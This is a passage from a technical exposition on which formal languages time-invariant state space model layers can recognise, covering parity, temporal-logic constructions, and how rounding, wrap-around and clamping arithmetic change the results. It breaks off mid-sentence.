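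For any fixed $L$, a time-invariant model can still compute parity correctly on all strings with at most $L$ ones. Sarrof and colleagues describe how to read a counter through the normalisation. A single layer keeps $2L+1$ copies of the count, all with the gate 1, and adds a different offset from $-L$ to $L$ to each copy before normalising. If the count is $n \le L$, the copy with offset $-n$ is zero, the copies with larger offsets are positive and those with smaller offsets are negative. Normalisation does not change signs, so the final function can find $n$ and look up its parity. For $L = 100$ this takes 201 coordinates, and 8 fractional bits are enough. The model is then correct on every string with at most 100 ones, however many zeros it contains. Above 100 ones, all the copies are positive, so the final function can no longer use their signs to distinguish between counts.

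Trained models fail much earlier than this. Khavari and colleagues trained a two-layer S4D model on parity for 8-bit strings. It reached 99.7% accuracy in training but about 50%, which is chance, on longer strings of up to 10,000 bits. An ordinary recurrent network scored 100% on both. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so a model can fit them without learning anything that generalizes to longer ones. The drop is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem alone does not explain it. Time-invariant layers can compute parity correctly well beyond 8 bits, but training did not find such a solution.

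### Irrational angles

Sarrof and colleagues give two reasons not to worry about irrational angles. First, rational angles are dense, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any given angle, so they expect that any solution with irrational angles would be "very hard to find". Second, a computer with finite precision cannot represent irrational numbers exactly.

The first reason is weak because irrational angles are also dense, and an angle drawn at random from the circle is irrational with probability 1.

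The second reason depends on how the computer stores the angle. If it stores the angle as a fraction $q$ of a full turn, $q is always rational and the theorem applies, although the blocks may be very long. With 24 fractional bits, $W$ can be as large as $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million. If the computer instead stores the angle $\theta$ in radians as a floating-point number, $\theta$ is rational and $\pi$ is not, so $\theta/2\pi$ is irrational and violates the theorem's condition unless $\theta = 0$.

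To multiply by the gate, the computer usually converts it to a real and an imaginary part and rounds both. The gate is then $A = a + bi$ with $a$ and $b$ rational, and its angle is rational only if it is a multiple of 45 degrees. To see this, divide $A$ by its mirror image $\bar A = a - bi$. The quotient is

$$\frac{A}{\bar A} = \frac{(a+bi)^2}{a^2+b^2},$$

which has size 1, twice the angle of $A$, and rational real and imaginary parts. If the angle of $A$ is rational, some power of this quotient equals 1. A standard fact of number theory is that only four numbers with rational parts have this property, namely 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$. Twice the angle is therefore a multiple of 90 degrees.

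For example, a gate that should rotate the state by a third of a turn has real part $-1/2$ and imaginary part $\sqrt3/2$. With 8 fractional bits, the imaginary part rounds to 222/256. The stored gate then has a magnitude of about 1.001, and its angle is an irrational number of degrees, about 119.97.

Taken literally, then, the theorem covers gates that are real, purely imaginary, or have real and imaginary parts of equal size. It leaves out nearly all the other complex gates that a machine can store in this form. The proof by Khavari and colleagues has the same gap. They write that every gate in an S4D layer has a rational $q$, which is not always true, and their theorem does not state this condition.

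Neither paper treats a single layer with one irrational angle, but a short additional argument settles this case. Let $A = re^{i\theta}$, where $\theta$ is an irrational fraction of a turn. On a string of ones, each step multiplies the state's offset from the fixed point $h^*$ by $A$, so the offset's direction rotates by $\theta$.

The multiples of an irrational angle $\theta$ are dense on the circle. For any $N$, if the circle is divided into $N$ equal arcs, two of the first $N+1$ multiples must lie in the same arc. Their difference is a rotation by less than $1/N$ of a turn, and it is not zero because $\theta$ is irrational. Repeating this rotation moves a point round the circle in steps shorter than $1/N$ of a turn, so some multiple of $\theta$ comes within $1/N$ of a turn of any given direction.

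If $\theta$ is irrational, so is $2\theta$, and the even multiples of $\theta$ are dense in the circle because they are the multiples of $2\theta$. The odd multiples are the same set rotated by $\theta$, so they are also dense. Every arc of the circle therefore contains directions the state takes after an even number of ones and directions it takes after an odd number.

Suppose the readout is continuous and separates "even" from "odd" by a fixed margin of at least some $\delta > 0$. If $r = 1$, the state stays on a circle around $h^*$, and some even and odd counts have states as close together as we like. The readout gives these states nearly equal values, which contradicts the margin. If $r < 1$, the state converges to $h^*$, so the readout's values all approach one another. If $r > 1$, normalisation removes the size of the state, and the output depends more and more on its direction alone.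 We can then pick a short arc on which the leading term is not zero and compare an even and an odd count there. If the state starts at $h^*$, it never moves and carries no information.

When $r = 1$, the same conclusion holds if the state is rounded, even with an arbitrary readout. Rounding divides the circle into finitely many arcs and perhaps a few single points, each of which the state visits at most once. Each arc contains states for both parities.

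The string length at which the layer fails depends on the angle. For example, the gate $e^{i}$ rotates the state by one radian, with initial state 1 and no increment. Because 710 radians is very nearly 113 full turns, states an even 710 steps apart almost coincide. It takes many more steps for states of opposite parity to come that close. If we compute the state exactly and round its real and imaginary parts to 8 fractional bits, even and odd counts never share a rounded state up to about 39,000 ones, so a large enough lookup table could be right for all of those strings. But 103,993 radians differs from 16,551 full turns by only 0.00002 radians, so strings of 1 and 103,994 ones give the same rounded state despite having opposite parity.

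The argument extends to a layer with one irrational angle and any number of rational ones. We choose $W$ based on the rational angles and feed the layer blocks of the form $10^{W-1}$. During each block, the irrational gate rotates the state by $W\theta$, which is still irrational.

Several irrational angles may be related to each other. For example, the gates $e^{i\theta}$ and $-e^{i\theta}$ both have irrational angles that differ by half a turn. Their states are in phase after an even number of steps and half a turn apart after an odd number, so comparing them gives the parity of the length. This comparison gives no information when the blocks have even length. More generally, $W$ has to cancel every such rational relation between the angles. The density theorem for several angles at once then covers a single layer whose state stays bounded. Growing states require more care, because the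 leading terms can nearly cancel at some times and the normalisation then magnifies what is left.

For two or more layers, the question remains open. The induction requires each layer to output a sequence that eventually repeats. A first layer with an irrational angle can produce outputs that take only finitely many values but never settle into a repeating pattern. The second layer adds up increments that keep changing, so the block recurrence no longer has a constant $c_i$. The density argument doesn't rule out a choice of second-layer gates that turns such a sequence into parity, though nobody seems to have found one.

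No later proof appears to have removed the angle condition for stacks. The closest later work, *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026), determines which groups a stack of complex diagonal layers of a given depth can track at finite precision. But its layers have input-dependent gates, which let them track parity directly.

### Matrices that cannot be diagonalised

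The theorem assumes that $A$ is diagonal. Sarrof and colleagues justify this by noting that the matrices of S4 and RetNet are diagonalisable, but not every matrix is. A tiny change to its entries can make any matrix diagonalisable, but this doesn't help at arbitrary lengths, because the effect of the change can grow without bound. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the state starts at (0, 0) and has (0, 1) added at each step. The second coordinate counts the steps and the first adds up those counts, so after $t$ steps the state is $(t(t-1)/2,\ t)$. If we change the lower right entry to $1-\varepsilon$, the second coordinate levels off at $1/\varepsilon$, and the first grows only in proportion to $t$.

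Every square matrix can be brought into Jordan form, in which it consists of blocks with one eigenvalue $\lambda$ along the diagonal and ones just above it. The powers of a $2 \times 2$ Jordan block are

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda & 1\\ 0 & \lambda\end{pmatrix}^t = \begin{pmatrix}\lambda^t & t\lambda^{t-1}\\ 0 & \lambda^t\end{pmatrix},$$

and a block of size $m$ adds factors up to $t^{m-1}$ in the same way.

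This polynomial growth does not bring back the alternation. If $\lambda$ has a rational angle, we choose $W$ as before and write $a = \lambda^W \ge 0$. For a block $A$ of size $m$, the matrix $M = A^W - aI$ satisfies $M^m = 0$, and therefore

$$A^{TW} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{T}{k}\,a^{T-k}M^k.$$

After $T$ repetitions of the input block, every entry of the state is a sum of fixed multiples of $a^T, Ta^T, T^2a^T$ and so on, plus a polynomial in $T$ from the increments. The readout analysis already allows for such terms, since gated units produce them even from diagonal layers. Eventually one term dominates and the signs stop alternating. The proof therefore extends to non-diagonalisable matrices whose eigenvalues all have rational angles, a step that Sarrof and colleagues do not spell out. For a format with finitely many values, the result also follows from applying Grazzi and colleagues'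 theorem on non-negative eigenvalues to $A^W$ instead of $A$.

All this assumes that the computer updates the state exactly and rounds only the result. If it rounds during the update, a non-diagonal matrix can behave quite differently from its diagonal form, if it has one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a version of Gated DeltaNet, a selective model with non-diagonal transitions. When the input never varies, the first layer applies the same symmetric matrix at every step. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so in exact arithmetic the state cannot alternate forever. But if the computer stores numbers as multiples of 1/25 and rounds the product of the matrix and the state, the model can recognise $(11)^*$. Nowak and colleagues show that a fixed matrix can even simulate any finite automaton if the computer clamps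 values between the additions of a single update.

### Other readouts

Sarrof and colleagues proved their parity result for selective layers with non-negative gates, but Alsmann and colleagues remark that the proof covers only a specific choice of output functions. For those layers, the restriction does not matter at fixed precision, because Alsmann and colleagues prove that such layers cannot recognise $(11)^*$, which is easier than parity. But the remark also applies to Theorem 13, which reuses the same analysis of mixing and normalisation.

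We cannot simply drop the restriction when the integer part is unbounded, because an arbitrary function could compute the parity from an exact counter. We can drop it, at least for real gates, when the total number of bits is fixed. Nowak and colleagues study a single real coordinate in floating-point arithmetic that rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. They prove that, up to ties, an update preserves the order of any two states if its gate is non-negative and reverses it if its gate is negative. They do not apply this result to time-invariant layers and the string 101010…, but doing so takes only a short argument.

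If the gate is fixed, two successive updates either both preserve order or both reverse it, so together they preserve it. Once a layer's input repeats with period 2, the map from one block end to the next therefore preserves order on a finite set of numbers. The state at block ends then moves in one direction until it stops, as in the argument of Alsmann and colleagues for non-negative gates. The state in the middle of the block also settles, so the state eventually repeats with period 2, and so does any function of the state and the input. By induction, this holds for every layer. A stack with real diagonal gates therefore cannot recognise parity in floating point, whatever its readouts compute and even though it rounds at every operation.

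The same reasoning works for purely imaginary gates with blocks of four, because multiplying by such a gate only swaps the real and imaginary parts, rescales them, and changes one sign. Any other complex gate mixes the two parts, so the order of the real parts after a step also depends on the imaginary parts. For those gates, with rounding at every step and an arbitrary readout, neither this argument nor Theorem 13 shows whether stacked layers can compute parity.

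## What time-invariant layers can compute

A time-invariant layer uses the same gates at every step, but different coordinates of the state can have different gates. A gate of 1/4 keeps the most recent symbols readable, a gate of 1 records whether a symbol has ever occurred, and a gate that rotates the state tracks the position in the string. Stacks of layers with these gates recognise many languages, including $(11)^*$, at every input length with a fixed number of bits.

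### Recalling recent symbols

Suppose the state is a single number with the gate 1/4, and each step adds the current bit $a_t$. Starting from 0, the state is

$$h_t = a_t + \tfrac14 a_{t-1} + \tfrac1{16} a_{t-2} + \tfrac1{64} a_{t-3} + \dots$$

The readout also receives the current symbol, so it can subtract $a_t$. The bits before $a_{t-1}$ contribute at most $1/16 + 1/64 + \dots = 1/12$. The remainder therefore lies between 0 and 1/12 if the previous bit was 0, and between 1/4 and 1/3 if it was 1. The gap between these ranges is 1/6 for strings of every length.

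Rounding the state to the nearest multiple of 1/256 at every step does not close the gap. Each step adds an error of at most 1/512, and every later step shrinks that error by a factor of four, so the total error never exceeds 1/384. Alsmann and colleagues recover the previous bit with a small ReLU network that outputs 0 on the lower range and 1 on the upper one. The construction comes from Sarrof and colleagues, who show that it still works with normalisation, because the state stays bounded and dividing it by its length leaves a gap of some fixed size.

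With a gate of 1/2, the binary digits of the state are the input bits, but rounding can make the previous bit unrecoverable. The older bits can together contribute up to $1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1/2$, as much as the previous bit. For example, the state is $1/2 - 1/1024$ after nine 1s and two 0s, and $1/2$ after the string 10. With 8 fractional bits, both round to $1/2$, although the previous bit was 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. In general, for a gate $r$ between 0 and 1, the previous bit's contribution exceeds the most that the older bits can contribute by $r - r^2/(1-r)$, which is positive only if $r$ is below 1/2.

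The readout can recover earlier symbols by undoing steps. Once it has $a_t$, it can compute $h_{t-1} = 4(h_t - a_t)$, read $a_{t-2}$ from that, and repeat. Each multiplication by 4 also magnifies the rounding error, so with 8 fractional bits this is safe only for the three symbols before the current one. Stacking layers avoids this limit, because if the first layer outputs the previous symbol, a second layer of the same kind outputs the one before it, and every layer keeps the full gap of 1/6. A model can then apply any rule that depends on a fixed number of recent symbols. *State Space Models Can Express n-Gram Languages* is about such rules, in which the last few words determine what may come next.

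### Recording that a symbol has occurred

A coordinate with gate 1 can record whether the string has contained a 1 so far by adding 1 for each 1 and nothing for each 0. The readout only has to distinguish zero from larger values, which a ReLU network can do by computing $\min(h, 1)$. In a bounded number format, the count eventually stops increasing, but this happens far above zero, so the answer stays correct. A normalised readout also works. With a constant 1 appended, the normalised vector is (0, 1) if no 1 has occurred, and its first entry is at least 0.7 otherwise.

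A gate of 1/2 would fail here because the trace of a single 1 halves at each step and, with 8 fractional bits, rounds to zero after about nine steps. A gate of 1 keeps the trace indefinitely but provides no way to erase it.

### Tracking the position modulo $m$

To track the position modulo $m$, Alsmann and colleagues use $m$ coordinates and a cyclic permutation matrix, which moves each coordinate's value to the next coordinate and the last value back to the first. For $m = 3$ the matrix and the states are

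$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad h_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad h_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad h_3 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The increment is zero, so the input does not affect these coordinates. The place of the single 1 gives the position modulo 3. All entries are exactly 0 or 1, so no rounding error arises.

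The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1, $e^{2\pi i/3}$ and $e^{-2\pi i/3}$. A diagonal layer can therefore compute the same remainder with one complex coordinate, using the modular counter of Khavari and colleagues. The two versions are equally good in exact arithmetic, but the diagonal one is worse on a computer. With 8 fractional bits, its stored gate falls slightly short of a third of a turn, as the previous section showed. Even with no other error, the state lags by 60 degrees after about 1,800 steps, and the readout starts to pick the wrong remainder.

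Real diagonal gates can track the position modulo 2, using the gate −1, but not modulo 3 or 4. The limit follows from the result of Nowak and colleagues that floating-point updates of a real coordinate either preserve order or reverse it. The only order-reversing rearrangement of a finite ordered set swaps the first and last elements, the second and second-to-last, and so on. Doing this twice restores the original arrangement, so no cycle is longer than 2.

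One layer with three coordinates can recognize the language $(11)^*$. Two coordinates track whether the position is even, using the $2 \times 2$ matrix that swaps them, and the third counts the 0s. Let $u$ be 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones, and let $v$ be 1 if a 0 has occurred and 0 otherwise. The readout $\max(0, u - v)$ is 1 exactly when the string has even length and consists only of 1s.

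Tracking the position modulo 2 does not help with parity, which is the number of 1s modulo 2. The strings 10 and 11 have the same length, so the swapping coordinates end in the same state, but 10 has an odd number of 1s and 11 has an even number. To track parity, the layer would have to swap the coordinates at every 1 and leave them unchanged at every 0, so its matrix would have to depend on the input. A second layer could use the position to count the 1s at even and odd positions separately, but the readout would still have to reduce the sum of these two growing counts modulo 2.

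### Timing a stimulus

Khavari and colleagues tested models on a task that requires timing a stimulus that starts at an unpredictable moment. The input signal is off for a random 20 to 40 steps, then on for exactly 10 steps, then off again, and so on for 200 steps. The model has to predict when each stimulus will end.

They also give an exact solution for a one-coordinate S4D layer, with the roles of 0 and 1 exchanged, so that the signal is normally 1 and drops to 0 for bursts of length $n$. The state starts at 1, the gate is $A = e^{2\pi i/n}$, and the increment is $1 - A$ for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The two updates are

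$$\text{after a 0:}\quad h \mapsto A h, \qquad\qquad \text{after a 1:}\quad h \mapsto 1 + A(h - 1).$$

Inputs 0 and 1 both rotate the state by the same angle, but a 0 rotates it about the point 0 and a 1 rotates it about the point 1. While the signal is 1, the state stays at 1 because that is the centre of the rotation. When a burst of 0s begins, the centre changes to 0 and the state moves around the unit circle. For $n = 4$, it passes through $i$, $-1$ and $-i$ and returns to 1 after the fourth 0. The readout predicts a 1 if the state is at 1 and a 0 otherwise. This predicts every symbol correctly except the first 0 of each burst, which can't be predicted from the preceding input.

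So a fixed transition can start and stop a clock, as long as the clock is back at its starting position when it stops. If a burst of the $n = 4$ layer ends after two 0s, the state is at −1. The following 1s then move it around a circle of radius 2 centred on 1, so it never reaches 1 again during those 1s.

In the experiments, trained S4D and Mamba models both predicted the end of the stimulus. They also succeeded on a signal with only two stimuli and a longer gap between them than any in training. When one stimulus followed another with no gap, S4D switched off where the first would normally have ended and then switched on again for the second, whereas Mamba did not predict the second.

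The rotating solution would produce the S4D result, since the state would go round the circle a second time, but the result does not show that training found that solution. The original task is also easier than modular counting, because a model that remembers the last eleven symbols can solve it by predicting the end after a 0 followed by ten 1s. Khavari and colleagues have no explanation of how Mamba solves the task, but its success doesn't conflict with its inability to count modulo 2.

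### A logic for these constructions

Alsmann and colleagues describe what such layers can do with a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Each formula is true or false at each position of a string, and the string belongs to the formula's language if the formula is true at the last position. The basic formulas state which symbol stands at the current position. "And", "or" and "not" combine formulas, and further operators look back in time:

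- "Yesterday $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ was true at the previous position. It is false at the first position.
- "Previously $\varphi$" is true if $\varphi$ is true now or was true at some earlier position.
- "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true if $\psi$ was true at some position up to now and $\varphi$ has been true at every position after that.
- A modular predicate is true if the current position leaves a given remainder when divided by a given number.

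For example, "previously (1 and yesterday 1)" describes the strings that contain 11. The model evaluates a formula from the inside out, with one coordinate for each part and one layer for each level of nesting. On the string 0110, the first layer computes "yesterday 1", which is false, false, true, true at the four positions. The second layer computes "1 and yesterday 1", which is false, false, true, false. The third layer applies "previously" and gets false, false, true, true. The last value is true, so the model accepts the string.

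"Yesterday" uses the gate 1/4, "previously" uses the gate 1, and the modular predicates use a permutation matrix. This proves their Theorem 7: at fixed precision, time-invariant models recognise every language that the logic can describe without "since". At log precision, they also recognise languages described with counting formulas. The fragment without "since" includes some star-free languages whose formulas are not obvious, such as $(01)^*$. Apart from the empty string, this language consists of the strings that begin with 0, end in 1, and have no two equal neighbours. The first position is the only one at which "yesterday (0 or 1)" is false, so the condition that the string begins with 0 can be written as "not previously (1 and not yesterday (0 or 1))".

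Theorem 7 is a lower bound. It guarantees that a model exists for every language in the fragment, but it does not rule out models for other languages. *Words and Temporal Graphs*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsmann, Noori and Lange, still lists it as a lower bound and gives only TC⁰ as an upper bound. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC⁰, so this upper bound does not exclude it.

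For layers that are both time-invariant and diagonal, the theorem holds only without the modular predicates. Alsmann and colleagues write that the construction also works for these layers because it needs no non-diagonal matrices. But their definition of a diagonal layer requires non-negative entries, and they prove in the same paper that such layers cannot recognise $(11)^*$, which the fragment can describe.

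### Remembering the last $b$ or $c$

Over the alphabet $\{a, b, c\}$, the formula "$a$ since $b$" describes the strings whose last symbol other than $a$ is a $b$. Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that no time-invariant model with fixed precision recognises this language (Conjecture 1).

A selective layer can track whether the last symbol other than $a$ was a $b$ or a $c$ with one coordinate. The gate is 1 at an $a$, which preserves the state, and 0 at a $b$ or $c$, which erases it, and a $b$ then adds 1. Selective models can recognise all star-free languages with this kind of memory. A time-invariant layer cannot switch between preserving and erasing, so reading a $b$ differs from reading a $c$ only in what it adds to the state. With a gate below 1, this difference fades during a long run of $a$s. With a gate of 1, it persists, but so do the contributions of all earlier $b$s and $c$s, and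 their sum does not depend on their order. Time-invariant layers can determine whether the first symbol other than $a$ was a $b$, since "previously ($b$ and not yesterday previously ($b$ or $c$))" is true exactly when it was.

The authors suggest two strings that a time-invariant model might confuse, for large $n$ and $m$:

$$a^n (c\,a^n\, b\,a^n)^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^n (b\,a^n\, c\,a^n)^m.$$

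They have the same length and the same number of each symbol, but only the first is in the language. This pair is inconclusive, because the strings also differ in their first symbol other than $a$, which a model can store. More generally, when $b$s and $c$s alternate, the last of them can be identified from the first and a counter that adds 1 for each $b$ and subtracts 1 for each $c$. The count is −1 after every $c$ and 0 after every $b$ if the first was a $c$, and 1 after every $b$ and 0 after every $c$ if the first was a $b$. Inputs with an irregular order are harder. With long runs of $a$s in between, the sequences $b, b, c$ and $b, c, b$ both start with a $b$ and both give a count of 1, but they end differently.

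According to Alsmann and colleagues, a proof is difficult because the matrix need not be diagonal, so the coordinates can influence one another, and because rounding and overflow make fixed-precision arithmetic hard to predict.

The second reason turns out to be decisive, because the conjecture is false for one ordinary kind of rounding. Suppose the computer rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 1/256 after every operation. A lower layer looks at the current and the previous symbol and outputs $u_t = 1$ if the more recent non-$a$ among them is a $b$, $u_t = -1$ if it is a $c$, and $u_t = 0$ if both are $a$. The next layer has the gate 5/8:

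$$h_t = \tfrac58\, h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The layer's state never gets much larger than 8/3 in magnitude. When a $b$ arrives and an $a$ follows, the layer adds 1 twice. Even from the worst starting point, $-8/3$, this takes the state to $-2/3$ and then to $7/12$, which is positive. Further $a$s shrink the state towards zero, but it never reaches zero because 5/8 of 1/256 rounds back up to 1/256. In the same way, a $c$ followed by any number of $a$s leaves the state at −1/256 or below. The readout accepts if $u_t = 1$, or if $u_t = 0$ and the state is positive, and this is correct for every string.

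This arithmetic meets the conditions that Alsmann and colleagues set for fixed precision: a constant number of bits, rounding that preserves order, and capping on overflow, which never occurs here. The construction works for any "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" if we replace $b$ by "$\psi$ is true" and $c$ by "neither is true". With this rounding, time-invariant stacks therefore recognise every star-free language. The conjecture remains open if the computer updates the state exactly and rounds it only when reading it out, because the trace of the last $b$ or $c$ then fades. *Words and Temporal Graphs* treats it as fact that time-invariant layers cannot express "since", without proving it.

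### Counting with a growing state

If the number of bits may grow with the input, a coordinate with the gate 1 can count as well as record that something has occurred. This lets the model recognize the language $a^nb^n$, which consists of the strings with some number of $a$s followed by the same number of $b$s. A counter that adds 1 for an $a$ and subtracts 1 for a $b$ takes the values 1, 2, 1, 0 on $aabb$. The model accepts if the count is zero at the end and no $a$ came directly after a $b$. It can check the second condition with "yesterday" and "previously".

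No model with a fixed total number of bits can do this. It has finitely many states, so two different numbers of $a$s, say $i$ and $j$, must put it in the same state. The model then gives the same answer to $a^ib^i$ and $a^jb^i$, but only the first is in the language. With log precision, or with the unlimited integer part that Sarrof and colleagues allow, the counter can hold any count up to the length of the input.

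Their readout has to detect whether the count is zero after normalisation has removed its size. The offset copies from the previous section solve this too. Three copies are enough here, with offsets −1, 0 and 1, because their signs all differ only when the count is zero.

Sarrof and colleagues use such counters for several other languages. For $a^nb^nc^n$, one counter compares the $a$s with the $b$s and another compares the $b$s with the $c$s. After each symbol of $aabbcc$, the two counts are (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0). This language is more complex than the context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. Balanced brackets of one type need only one counter, which must end at zero and never go negative.

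The counting formulas in Theorem 7 work in the same way. They count the positions so far at which various formulas were true, multiply each count by a whole-number weight, and compare the sum with a constant. At fixed precision, Alsmann and colleagues allow only positive weights. A condition such as "at least five 1s" can then still be checked correctly, because a count that gets stuck at the largest available value has already passed five.

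As the count grows, the result of comparing it with a constant changes at most twice, once when the count reaches the constant and once when the count passes it. Parity changes at every 1, so the formula for $a^nb^n$ has no counterpart for parity, even though one exact counter holds all the information needed to recognize either language.

| Language | Can time-invariant models recognise it? | Reason |
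|---|---|---|
| Strings containing 11 | Yes, at fixed precision | The gate 1/4 recalls the previous symbol and the gate 1 records that 11 has occurred |
| $(01)^*$ | Yes, at fixed precision | The same two gates check the first symbol and all neighbouring pairs |
| $(11)^*$ | Yes, at fixed precision | A swap matrix or the gate −1 tracks whether the position is even |
| Length divisible by 3 | Yes with a permutation matrix, no with real diagonal gates | Real diagonal gates give cycles of length at most 2 |
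| Last non-$a$ symbol is $b$ | Yes if every operation rounds to the nearest value, open if the state is exact and rounded only when read | Rounding can preserve a trace that would otherwise fade |
| $a^nb^n$ | Yes at log precision, no with a fixed total number of bits | The difference between the counts can grow without limit |
| Parity | No, with normalised readouts, $p$ fractional bits and rational angles | The transition is the same for a 0 and a 1, and the readout cannot reduce a growing count modulo 2 |

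## How the answer depends on the computer arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, reading the symbol $x$ takes the state of a time-invariant layer from $h$ to $Ah + B(x)$. A computer that stores the state after every step applies a different map,

$$h \mapsto R\big(Ah + B(x)\big),$$

where $R$ replaces each number with one that the format can hold. In the proof of Theorem 13, by contrast, Sarrof and colleagues solve the recurrence exactly and round only afterwards.

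The difference matters because $R$ is not linear. An ordinary recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton because it has a nonlinear function inside its loop, and rounding at every step puts a nonlinear function inside the state space model's loop too. Whether this helps with parity depends on what $R$ does to large numbers, so the answer differs between floating-point formats, integers that wrap around and integers that stop at a maximum.

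### Finitely many stored values

If every stored number has a fixed total number of bits, the model is a finite automaton and recognises only regular languages. Alsmann and colleagues credit this bound to *Limits of Deep Learning*, by Zubić and colleagues. Parity is a regular language, so the bound does not rule it out.

Whether a model can compute parity depends on how it moves among its finitely many states. If the model repeatedly receives a block containing a single 1, its states at the block ends eventually repeat in a cycle. The correct answer changes at every block end, so the cycle must have even length for every such block, however many zeros surround the 1. A model fails on parity if any of these blocks leads to a cycle of odd length, for example if the state at the block ends stops changing.

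### Why floating-point counters stall

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a significand with a fixed number of binary digits, and a power of 2. In the 32-bit format the significand has 24 digits, so neighbouring numbers are 1 apart between $2^{23}$ and $2^{24}$, and 2 apart between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$.

A counter that adds 1 at a time is exact up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$. The next sum, $2^{24}+1$, lies halfway between two representable numbers. The usual rule rounds ties to the number whose significand ends in 0, which here is $2^{24}$. The same rounding happens at every later 1, so the stored count stays at $2^{24}$, which is even, whether the true count is even or odd.

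Counters stall much earlier in 16-bit formats than in the 32-bit format, where they last for millions of words. The bfloat16 format has the same range of exponents as the 32-bit format but only 8 significant bits, so its counter stalls at $2^8 = 256$, which can happen within a page of text. The other common 16-bit format has 11 significant bits, so its counter stalls at 2,048.

Changing the rounding rule does not make the count correct. If the computer always rounds up, the bfloat16 counter no longer stalls at 256. It goes to 258, then 260, and later moves in steps of 4 and 8, so every number it stores from 256 on is even.

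A layer might track parity without counting. Nowak and colleagues rule this out for non-negative gates. They prove in Theorem J.11 that a stack of diagonal layers with such gates recognises only star-free languages in floating point, and parity is not star-free. The theorem holds because updates with non-negative gates preserve the order of the stored values. It assumes a fixed order of operations and excludes the error value NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as $\infty - \infty$, but it puts no limit on the readout. As shown earlier, the same argument covers all real diagonal gates if the transition is fixed.

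### Integers that wrap around

Unsigned integers on most processors behave like a car's odometer. With 4 bits the values run from 0 to 15, and adding 1 to 15 gives 0. In this arithmetic, a one-coordinate layer from Nowak and colleagues recognises parity. It starts at 15, and its update is

$$z \leftarrow z + 8x \pmod{16}.$$

A 0 leaves the state unchanged. The first 1 takes it from 15 to $23 - 16 = 7$, and the next takes it to $7 + 8 = 15$. The state is 15 after an even number of ones and 7 after an odd number, so the readout only has to distinguish these two values. In binary they are 1111 and 0111. Adding 8 flips the leading bit, and any carry out of that bit is discarded.

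The gate is 1 for both symbols, so the layer is time-invariant, and its gate has a rational angle. Only the arithmetic separates it from the layers covered by Theorem 13. Here is the same recurrence on a string of ones in four arithmetics:

| Arithmetic | State after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integers | 15, 23, 31, 39, 47 | Grows without limit |
| 32-bit floating point | 15, 23, 31, 39, 47 | Gets stuck at $2^{27}$, after about 16.8 million ones |
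| 4-bit integers capped at 15 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | Never changes |
| 4-bit integers that wrap around | 15, 7, 15, 7, 15 | Alternates for ever |

The order argument doesn't apply to wrap-around arithmetic, because wrap-around doesn't preserve order. The number 7 is smaller than 15, but adding 8 modulo 16 exchanges them. Wrap-around also avoids having to read parity off a growing count, because the addition itself reduces the count modulo 2 and the state takes only two values. These values remain distinct after normalisation. With a constant 1 appended, the vectors (15, 1) and (7, 1) become about (0.998, 0.067) and (0.990, 0.141), which are easy to tell apart with 8 fractional bits.

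The trick works only for some moduli. Adding 4 instead of 8 counts the ones modulo 4, and adding 2 counts them modulo 8. But an update $z \mapsto az + b$ on $p$-bit integers is reversible only if $a$ is odd. There are $2^{p-1}$ odd choices of $a$ and $2^p$ choices of $b$, so the reversible updates form a group of $2^{2p-1}$ elements, and the length of every cycle is a power of 2. Nowak and colleagues conclude that in this arithmetic, no stack of diagonal layers can compute whether the number of ones is divisible by 3, even if the gates depend on the input.

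This example conflicts with a claim by Sarrof and colleagues about their own results. In an appendix, they consider bounding the integer part too. They reason that this setting is more restricted, so their negative results for parity must still hold, and they call the results "highly robust to variations of the finite precision assumption". The inference fails because a bounded format also needs a rule for overflow. One such rule, wrap-around, is an operation that their original setting lacks and that parity requires.

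Nowak and colleagues slightly overcorrect when they write that the impossibility theorem for non-negative gates depends on an unstated assumption of floating-point arithmetic. Sarrof and colleagues do state an arithmetic, with $p$ fractional bits and no limit on the integer part. Nothing overflows in that arithmetic, so the wrapping layer is a counterexample only to the claim that the theorem carries over to every bounded format, not to the theorem as stated.

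### Integers that stop at a maximum

Many machine-learning systems handle overflow by saturation, or clamping, which replaces any result above the largest representable value with that value and any result below the smallest with the smallest. Saturation preserves order, so it does not help a layer with real diagonal gates, but it can help a great deal if the matrix mixes coordinates.

A small example, constructed here for illustration, has two coordinates $u$ and $v$, both starting at −1. The computer works out each full sum and then clamps it to the range from −1 to 1:

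$$u \leftarrow \text{clamp}(u - v + 2x - 1), \qquad v \leftarrow \text{clamp}(u - v + 2x - 3).$$

Both right-hand sides use the old values of $u$ and $v$. Only three states ever occur:

| State $(u, v)$ | Number of ones so far | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | even | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | odd | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | even | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

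The difference $u - v$ is 2 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. At each step, $u$ becomes 1 if the count so far was odd, the new symbol is a 1, or both. The other coordinate, $v$, becomes 1 only if both conditions hold. The new count is odd when exactly one condition holds, so $u - v$ again gives the parity.

The matrix contributes almost nothing to this. It is

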